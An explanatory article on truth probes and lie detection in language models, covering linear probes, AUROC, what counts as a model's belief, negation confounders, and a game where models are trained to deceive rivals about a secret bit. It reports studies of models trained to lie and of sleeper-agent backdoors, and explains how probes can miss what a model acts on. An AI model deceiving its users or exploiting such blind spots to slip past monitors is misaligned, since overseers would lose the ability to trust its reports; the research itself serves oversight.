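# Probe readings and the beliefs that govern a language model's behaviour

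## What a probe reads and how its reading can differ from what a model acts on

A language model is a program that predicts text. As it processes text, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some property of the text from those numbers. Researchers have built probes for parts of speech, verb tense and, since about 2022, truth. A truth probe takes the activations a model computes while processing a sentence and returns a score for whether the sentence is true. Philosophers dispute whether models believe anything, but if the score showed what a model believes, researchers could detect lies by comparing it with what the model says.

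### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model gives each token a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward step (a small neural network, or MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt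 "New Orleans is in", after which a good model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, and the running total at each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write it out as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector after layer L is

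h_L = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and A_k and M_k are what the attention and feed-forward steps of layer k add. This matters for probing because whatever layer 5 writes may still be there at layer 30, whether or not any layer in between has picked it up. And since attention only carries information forward, the vector at the last token of a sentence is the first that can reflect the whole sentence. Truth probes therefore usually read there.

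### Fitting a linear probe and scoring it

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations:

score = w·h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + … + w_dh_d + b.

Here h is the activation vector at one chosen layer and token, w holds one weight for each of its d coordinates, and b is a constant. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". To fit the probe, a researcher needs statements already known to be true or false. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) builds most of its statements from tables. For example, a table of the elements gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and substituting a value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The researcher runs every statement through the model, stores h each time, and adjusts w and b until true statements score high and false ones low. The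 model's own weights do not change.

The researcher also has to choose which layer to probe, and with dozens to choose from, one may do well by luck. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of models that mix up which item in a prompt goes with which, guards against this by splitting each run's 600 trials into thirds. It fits the probe on the first 200 trials, picks the layer using the next 200, and calculates the result from only the last 200.

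Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a lie detector, because lies may be rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements and 10 of them are lies. A detector that labels every statement honest is right 99% of the time but catches no lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, so this detector scores 50%. A detector that catches nine of the ten lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest statements scores a respectable 92.5%, even though about 50 of its 59 alarms are false.

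Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where one sets the threshold for an alarm. It is the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, with ties counting half. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest statements score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every lie below every honest statement gets 0.

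### From grammar to lies

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. A year later, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear probes to the layers of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In one network, the probes' error rate in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer listed.

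In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) extended probing from grammar to truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find the knowledge represented inside a model, as distinct from its output. They fitted a linear probe without truth labels, training it only to give the "yes" and "no" answers to a question probabilities that add up to one and to favour one answer strongly. In one test, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, but the misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models.

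In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". They trained a classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on all but one of six topics and tested it on the topic left out. It distinguished true sentences from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Asking one of the same models directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did barely better than chance. The result is real, but "lying" overstates it. The labels recorded whether a sentence was true, whereas a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and the models had no reason to deceive anyone. Probes of this type also turned out to do badly on negated sentences.

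### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. The model uses the information if changing it changes what the model says or does.

Being able to decode a property from a layer shows little on its own. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can contain more information about the input than the input itself does. The layers put that information into a convenient form. A powerful enough probe could do this itself, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well probes can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, while a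 linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear, although even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether the information is in the model or in the probe. Belinkov asks whether the model uses what the probe finds, which he says early work had largely taken for granted. The probe is trained after the model, in a separate step that doesn't involve the task for which the model computed its activations.

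*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can recover information that is no help with the task a network was trained on. Networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses (chance was 50%). Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks started with random word vectors instead, tense probes reached only 60% to 63%.

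For truth probes, the evidence is newer and comes from experiments that remove features. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that only the probe used flipped 6% of the model's outputs, while removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped up to 27%.

### A model with two coordinates

A toy model shows how a perfect probe can go wrong. Its activations have two coordinates, h = (a, b), where b is now a coordinate and the probe's constant is zero. The model answers "true" if b is positive and "false" if b is negative, regardless of a. In the training statements, a = b = +1 for all truths and a = b = −1 for all falsehoods.

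The weights w = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (1, 0) both give every truth a score of +1 and every falsehood a score of −1, so both probes have 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 1. Any weights of the form (t, 1 − t) produce the same scores on the training statements, so those statements can't determine which weights to choose. A fitting method that favours small weights will produce (0.5, 0.5), but that choice reflects the method rather than the model.

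For an input with a = +1 and b = −1, the score is t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1, which ranges from −1 to +1 as t goes from 0 to 1. The probe (1, 0) reads "true", the probe (0.5, 0.5) reads 0, and the model acts on "false". The last column of the table gives each probe's AUROC for predicting the model's answer when all four combinations of a and b are equally common.

| Weights | Score at (+1, +1) | Score at (−1, −1) | Score at (+1, −1) | AUROC, all four combinations |
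|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.875 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

When the probe (1, 0) is applied at (+1, +1), changing only a flips the reading but not the answer, so the probe reads information that the model does not act on. Changing only b flips the answer but not the reading, so the probe also misses information that the model does act on. Both errors must be ruled out before a probe's reading can support a claim about what the model believes. A probe can make one error without the other. The probe (0.5, 0.5) responds to both b and the unused coordinate a, so it makes only the first error. If the model instead answered by the sign of a + 2b, the probe (1, 0) would make only the second, because it would read a, which the model uses, but miss b, which determines the answer.

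### What each error does to a lie detector

Suppose an operator flags a statement whenever the model asserts it and the probe reads "false". If the probe reads information that the model does not act on, the operator can flag an honest mistake. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model picked the wrong value from a set of candidates. In one condition, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right value in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the chance rate. *Legible Failures* finds a smaller gap of the same kind across 14 models, with probes beating their baseline by about 20 percentage points on questions that a model got wrong. A simpler explanation for these results than concealment is that the right value was in the residual stream but the steps that produced the answer failed to retrieve it. If so, an operator who punishes or retrains a model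 on such evidence is treating a retrieval failure as dishonesty. The probe can also wrongly reassure the operator when the unused information happens to agree with what the model says.

If the probe misses information that the model acts on, the detector raises no alarm and the operator concludes that nothing is wrong. For example, a bookkeeping assistant might report an invoice as paid but treat it as unpaid in every later step. The information that guides those steps may be at a layer or token that the probe doesn't read, or in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. Barez and colleagues therefore count it as a misuse of probing to infer from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. For oversight, a miss is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, because it gives nobody a reason to check the model's statement.

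Barez and colleagues grant that a probe can be good enough for detection even if nobody has shown that the model uses the direction it reads. Their example is a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's weights were the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. The same survey counts early detection and triage among the proper uses of probes, but counts judging a model's safety by them among the improper ones. The toy model suggests why, since the probe (1, 0) detects perfectly as long as a and b agree, but its score can't be used to tell when they stop agreeing.

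## Deciding what would count as the model's belief

Testing whether a truth probe reads a model's belief requires first deciding what counts as that belief. Suppose a user tells a model to play a staunch flat-earther and then asks it to plan a voyage from Sydney to Valparaíso in Chile. The shortest route is about 11,300 km on a globe. On the usual flat-earth map, a disc with the North Pole at its centre, the two ports are about 25,600 km apart. A ship that covers 500 km a day would need food for about 23 days on the globe and about 51 on the disc. The model declares that the Earth is flat, then orders food for 23 days. If a probe reads "false" on the declaration, whether it has detected a lie depends on which of these counts as the model's belief: what its plan relies on, what it would say as an ordinary assistant, or what its character holds.

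### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. Researchers can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar on either and seeing which bet the person takes. Nobody can pay a model, and it might not care about money. But researchers can inspect and change every activation in a model, which they can't do with a person.

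Accuracy means that the readings are mostly correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It is required because beliefs can help explain why a model performs well only if many of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that it reads the model's beliefs, because researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, which most people also accept and can easily verify online. A probe that classifies "The Earth is round" as true could be responding to any of these properties. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that truth probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted opinion. High accuracy can also depend on phrasing. When Herrmann and Levinstein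 tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence means that the readings are consistent with each other. If p(A) is the probability a probe gives to sentence A, then p(not A) should equal 1 − p(A), and p(A and B) should not exceed p(A). Sentences with the same meaning should get the same reading, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match "the dog is to the left of the cup". Without coherence, we couldn't say what the model takes the world to be like. Coherence can also be tested without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one.

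Coherence alone, though, is far too weak a test of whether a reading captures the model's beliefs. If we choose any possible world and score each sentence 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is not, the scores obey every law of probability. This is true even of a world where the Earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre, so a perfectly coherent reading might describe only that world.

Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects, so a probe fitted on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about plants. The reason for requiring this is largely practical. Overseers most want to read beliefs on questions whose answers they don't have, and they can't fit a new probe without those answers. A model could still track truth in a different way for each subject, without having a single representation of it. Uniformity alone can't identify a belief, because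 a direction that tracks how often people write a sentence might work equally well for cities and plants.

Use means that the model relies on the representation when it works out what to output, as an agent relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should switch from the umbrella to the newspaper. An effect on the output is not enough to show use, because pushing along a direction for answering "yes" would also change many answers without changing any belief about umbrellas.

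### Why use is the hardest condition to test

It is simple to test whether a model uses a representation of grammar. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect, because its effect depends on what the believer wants. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help an honest model to inform and a deceptive one to deceive, so the same belief leads to very different outputs.

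In the voyage case, suppose researchers change what they take to be the model's belief from globe to disc. If the model wants the crew to arrive safely, its food order should rise from 23 days to 51. If it wants to strand the crew, it could leave the order at 23 days, which is too little for the longer route. So an unchanged order might mean that the researchers changed the wrong direction, or that they changed the right one in a model with an unexpected goal. They can tell which only by assuming a goal or measuring it, and a goal is no easier to measure than a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that probing doesn't obviously extend from beliefs to goals, because fitting a probe requires independent information about what the goals are.

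Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out conditions for a simpler case, in which activations represent a property of the input such as a word's part of speech. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She includes the third condition because representations should explain failures as well as successes. In her example, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One might explain the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, but only if its activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

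Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information condition to their accuracy condition, and her use condition to their own use condition. Her list has no counterpart to their coherence and uniformity conditions. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant, since any representation of truth could mark a sentence wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The condition is still useful for a belief probe, because a probe that reads a model's beliefs has to be mistaken about the world wherever the model is. A probe that stays correct in those cases is tracking the facts, and a test that rewards only accuracy will score it above one that reads the model's beliefs.

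In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream and to single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step. In large models the probes separated truths from falsehoods well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Probes fitted on varied data found truth directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts.

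This is better evidence than accuracy alone, and it counts against an earlier worry that the truth direction isn't uniform across statements. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the direction differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. But even reliable steering doesn't show that the model uses the direction as a belief unless its behaviour changes as it would if the belief had changed, given the model's goals. Moderate coherence is also a weakness. If a probe gives high scores to both "the Earth is round" and "the Earth is not round", an overseer can't learn from either score what the model believes.

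### The state that guides action

According to functionalism, a state is a belief because of what it does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers apply this to models by listing the functions of a belief and checking whether a candidate internal state performs them. In the voyage case, they would look for the state that determines the food order. Suppose altering one representation of the Earth's shape changes the order from 23 days to 51, and also changes the ship's course and expected date of arrival. Then the model believes the Earth is round, regardless of its stated answer. This account is useful for oversight because it identifies the belief that will shape what the model does next.

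Chalmers connects this question to theories of how mental states get their content. Most of these theories appeal to information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it brings about). As evidence of use, he cites an experiment on a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found activations that a probe read as a black piece on a certain square and changed them so that the probe read the piece as white. The network then made moves that suited a white piece there.

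Chalmers eventually wants a running log of an AI system's "propositional attitudes", such as its beliefs, goals and suppositions. For the flat-earther, the log might list a goal of sounding like a flat-earther and a judgement that Valparaíso is 11,300 km away. The log would have to record the attitude as well as the content, since a model can believe that the Earth is flat, suppose it for the sake of argument or aim to make someone else believe it. A truth probe returns one score, which doesn't show which of these attitudes the model has.

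Different states may guide different actions, which is a problem for functionalism. One state might produce the flat-earther's speeches and another the food order. Much of what a language model does is talk, so counting only the state behind the food order would be arbitrary. A functionalist then has to rank the actions or accept that the model has two conflicting beliefs.

### The belief that best explains behaviour

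Interpretationists don't require a believer to have any particular internal state. Daniel Dennett, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), holds that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if one can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this method the intentional stance. In Donald Davidson's related project of radical interpretation (1973), an interpreter tries to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis's 1974 version lets the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. Chalmers observes that the task is more realistic for AI than for people, because researchers have nearly complete access to an AI system's computations.

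Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into an experiment. They presented models with 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j, the assumed relationship was

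log(P_j / (1 − P_j)) = α_j + β_j log(z / (1 − z)),

where P_j is the chance that the model chooses "yes". The constants α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and stay the same from case to case, so only z can explain why the model treats one patient differently from another. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. These results resolve much of Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about behavioural evidence, at least where a model has no reason to hide anything.

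Role-play is harder to interpret because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. A model might say "The Earth is flat" because it believes this and is sincere, or because it believes the opposite and is acting. The order for 23 days' food shows that the model is acting, but only because it slipped. A more careful actor would order food for 51 days, and everything in the conversation would then be consistent with a sincere belief that the Earth is flat. The interpreter would need behaviour from outside the role, or evidence from the activations, to tell the difference.

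### The assistant's belief and the character's belief

One way to observe the model's behaviour outside the role is to question the ordinary assistant. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as its helpful assistant character when it has no incentive to lie. To establish it, they ask each question five times with the system prompt for a helpful assistant. They drop questions that the assistant answers incorrectly, because they want to test detectors on knowledge that the model demonstrably has. A statement that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it agrees with the character that the model is playing, such as a flat-earther, one of the 15 characters they use.

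Their reason is safety, since a falsehood misinforms the reader equally whether the model was deceiving or acting. The definition is also easy to apply, which probably matters more in practice than any philosophical merit. It is similar to but stricter than a criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes. Under that criterion, a model believes something if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked directly.

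This approach treats acting as lying, but a user who asks for a flat-earther and gets one has not been deceived. It is also not simple to establish that a model has no incentive to lie, since this again requires knowing its goals. Consistent answers can mislead too. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that mild interference from the context can change models' answers even on facts they had stated with perfect consistency.

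It is unclear why the assistant's beliefs should take precedence over the flat-earther's. Models learn from text by people of every opinion and can speak for any of them. The assistant is one more of these characters, and later training makes it the default. There is also evidence that a belief formed during a conversation can differ from what the model says elsewhere and still govern its behaviour. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) found that models take back an answer only when their internal state represents it as wrong while they are producing it. That state often disagreed with the same models' answers to separate factual questions, and steering it changed whether they took the answer back.

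Still, a model can represent a character's belief without holding it, much as a novelist can keep track of what a murderer thinks without agreeing. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), capable models told that Anna believes a red cup is blue answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. Playing a part may work in the same way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changes its statements far more than its truth readings. A model that plays a flat-earther but orders food for 23 days also seems to represent the character's belief without holding it. If it planned every leg of the voyage as if the Earth were a disc, the comparison with a novelist would be much less convincing.

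A belief might also belong to a single run of a model, which is a smaller unit than either character. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, started separate continuations from the same point and measured the belief in each. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one run rather than to the model as a whole.

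### Several partial beliefs, or none

A model may have several separate fragments of belief about the Earth's shape, rather than the single belief that all these accounts are meant to identify. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if it believed the tower was there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". There seems to be no clear answer to whether it believed that the tower was in Rome. A flat-earther might similarly use the globe for distances and the disc for everything else.

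Chalmers thinks the word "belief" covers several notions and that disputes over which is the real one are partly verbal. For those who object that only minds have beliefs, he offers "generalized propositional attitudes", belief-like states that do not require a mind. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's probabilities are about which token comes next, so they don't measure how strongly it believes a proposition. The paper adds that the training text is incoherent and that it is unclear why a model of that text should be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that meets their conditions. They would then see little use in talking of beliefs.

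Smolin and Wilder's results make it hard to deny outright that the most capable models have beliefs. If one number predicts both what a model says about a patient and what it decides, that number functions as a degree of belief, even if no token probability equals it. Their cases didn't involve role-play, however, so a model playing a flat-earther may still have fragmented beliefs, with one state guiding its speech and another its planning. A statement could then agree with one state and contradict the other, and no further fact would settle which state is *the* belief. The drawback of accepting this view is that a lie detector would have no single belief to compare the statement with.

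### How the choice changes what counts as a lie

Researchers who build lie detectors mostly define lying by what the speaker believes, but they disagree about when the model must hold that belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) requires the model to know that it is lying in the same context where it makes the statement. The paper allows that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its statement is not a lie.

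Other work looks for the contrary belief in the model's answers to other prompts. *How to catch an AI liar* counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary prompts. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection competition, describes a similar rule, which the organisers took from a set of tests called Liars' Bench. The rule is to establish the model's belief by asking it several times without any pressure to lie, then use that belief to label statements made under pressure.

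Cooney and colleagues describe this second approach as requiring the contrary belief in "any context", but they cannot mean this quite literally. A model might treat the Earth as flat in one conversation and round in another, and then calling it flat and calling it round would both count as lies in every conversation. In practice, researchers choose a neutral context and use the belief the model holds there.

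The table applies three definitions of belief to the flat-earther. It assumes that the model's goal is for the crew to arrive safely, so the food order shows which shape of the Earth its planning relies on.

| Statement | Food ordered | Judged by the belief guiding the plan | Judged by the default belief | Judged by the character's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is flat" | 23 days | Lie | Lie | Honest |
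| "The Earth is flat" | 51 days | Honest | Lie | Honest |
| "The Earth is round", said to win a shipping contract | 51 days | Lie | Honest | Lie |

The last row shows a problem with using the default belief. The model says something true in order to mislead its customer about the plan, and a detector with default-belief labels would probably not flag it. In the middle row, a false statement counts as honest if the model has fully adopted the role, which is a problem for anyone who wants to stop falsehoods from reaching users.

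Chalmers's distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs explains why the middle row matters so much for probes. A dispositional belief is one that a system has even when it isn't thinking about the matter. In a neural network, the weights would store it. An occurrent belief, or judgement, is active at a given moment and shows up in the activations. Asking a model in a neutral context reveals what it can bring to mind, but a probe reads only the activations of the current run. If nothing in the role-play activates what the model has stored about the globe, no probe can read it, yet under default-belief labels the probe would be scored as missing a lie.

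Labels that depend on a statement's context avoid this problem but are much harder to produce. As Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, showing that a model holds a contrary belief while making a statement is already a form of lie detection. A test set built this way can contain only lies that some method can expose. Default-belief labels are therefore the practical choice for catching falsehoods that a model could have avoided, but a claim that a model is knowingly deceiving someone needs evidence from the conversation itself. A detector's score under one kind of label can't substitute for its score under the other.

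## Choosing training examples that separate truth from what goes with it

Under any definition of belief, researchers have to fit the probe on labelled examples, and the labels limit what its readings can mean. If every true sentence in the training set is also widely accepted, the probe may track acceptance instead of truth. Acceptance is then a confounder, a property that goes together with truth in the examples. Fitting can separate the two only if some examples are true but not widely accepted, or widely accepted but false, so researchers have to think of the confounder before they collect the data.

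### Negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on a topic left out of its training. This test cannot rule out a confounder that all the topics share, and few of their sentences contained a negation.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probe's accuracy dropped on negated sentences, as mentioned earlier. About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracy across three late layers.

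| Test topic | Affirmative sentences | Negated sentences, no negated set in training | Negated sentences, other topic's negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on negated sentences from the other topic. The probes still did only a little better than guessing.

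The size of the drop hints at what the original probes were tracking. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a negated sentence the same reading as the original, so it would be right only where it had previously been wrong, which for scientific facts is about 18% of the time. A probe that tracked "true and contains no negation" would classify every negated sentence as false and be right about half the time. The observed accuracy of 37% to 41% lies between these figures, so the probes may have tracked some mixture of the two. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that the probes learned some feature that goes with truth in the training data but not much beyond it.

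Readers of *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected to the choice of layers. They argued that late layers deal mostly with the next token and that middle layers are better for abstract properties. Azaria and Mitchell's results give this some support, since their probe on Llama 2 7B averaged 83% accuracy at the middle layer and 71% at the last. The negation failure may therefore be partly due to the layers Levinstein and Herrmann probed, as well as to the training sentences.

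Negation is easy to add to a training set, but other confounders are harder to handle. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, such as being socially acceptable to assert or being written in the style of Wikipedia, and argue that researchers can't remove them all and still label every sentence with confidence. Sentences such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices" have no clear label. Mistaken labels can also reward a probe for tracking common belief. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true, and a probe that calls it true is marked correct. To measure how much such labelling choices matter, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the definition of "true" behind the labels and measuring how far the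 probe's boundary between true and not true moves.

A probe trained on perfectly accurate labels still learns to predict the labels, which may differ from what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but are the opposite of what he believes.

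### A game with a secret bit

Confounders are easier to study when the experimenter controls them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model should tell a secret to allies and lie about it to rivals. The prompt states the secret, a single bit, in a sentence such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The prompt also supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, with new letters on every trial, so that the letter the model is about to output doesn't reveal the bit. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers.

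| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A natural way to build a truth probe is to fit it on trials where the model is expected to be honest, then test it on trials where the model might lie. In this game, those are the ally trials and the rival trials. But on ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". The probe could be reading either one, and more ally data can't settle which. The same problem arose with the toy model, whose coordinates *a* and *b* were equal in every training statement.

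### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

Suppose a researcher fits two probes on ally trials, one to the true bit and the other to the prescribed answer. Both fits use the same activations and labels, so the two probes have the same weights and give each trial the same score s.

Now take two random rival trials: x, whose true bit is 1, and y, whose true bit is 0. A detector of the true bit should score x higher, so

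AUROC(truth) = P(s(x) > s(y)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(y)).

The prescribed answer is 0 for x and 1 for y. A detector of the prescribed answer should therefore score y higher, so

AUROC(answer) = P(s(y) > s(x)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(y)).

Either x scores higher, y scores higher or they tie, so these probabilities sum to one, and

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(answer) = 1.

For example, if two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.3 and 0.1, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.9 and 0.2, the trial with a true bit of 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs. The AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

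This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does. A probe with an AUROC near 0 for truth therefore has an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer, and one can describe it as either a very bad truth probe or a nearly perfect answer probe.

### What probes fitted on allies and on both speakers read

Jayabahu trained Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In all three training runs, the model learned to deceive rivals on every trial tested. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in every run.

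The score of 1.000 shows that the model still represented the bit in a form that a weighted sum could recover. On its own, the 0.006 could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The same contrast appeared in reward-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, where the ally-fitted probes scored 0.056 and 0.023. It also appeared when Jayabahu instructed Gemma to deceive rivals, without any reward training.

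In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe still read the bit well at layer 16 of 42, and its AUROC began to fall at around layers 24 to 26. This fits the complaint that Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers, since activations near the output may depend more on the answer the model is about to give.

Reversing the ally-fitted probe would also rank rival trials correctly, but the probe fitted on both speakers is not just a reversed copy. At the final layer, the two probes' weight vectors were between 54° and 58° apart in four reward-trained models, whereas a reversed copy would be 180° away. Nor can the probe be adding up the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. Let p be the prescribed answer, and let r be 1 for a rival and 0 for an ally. A weighted sum up + vr + c that is positive exactly when the true bit is 1 would have to satisfy

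c < 0, u + c > 0, u + v + c < 0 and v + c > 0.

Adding the two positive quantities gives u + v + 2c > 0, and adding the two negative ones gives u + v + 2c < 0. These contradict each other, so the probe must be using something else in the activations, such as the bit itself.

Jayabahu did not compare the probes on equal amounts of data. The probe fitted on both speakers had 700 trials, and the one fitted on the ally alone had roughly 350. Sample size probably explains little of the gap, because more ally trials could not have separated two labels that are identical in every ally trial, but nobody has measured how much it explains. Fitting the better probe also requires rival trials with known answers, and an overseer may have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

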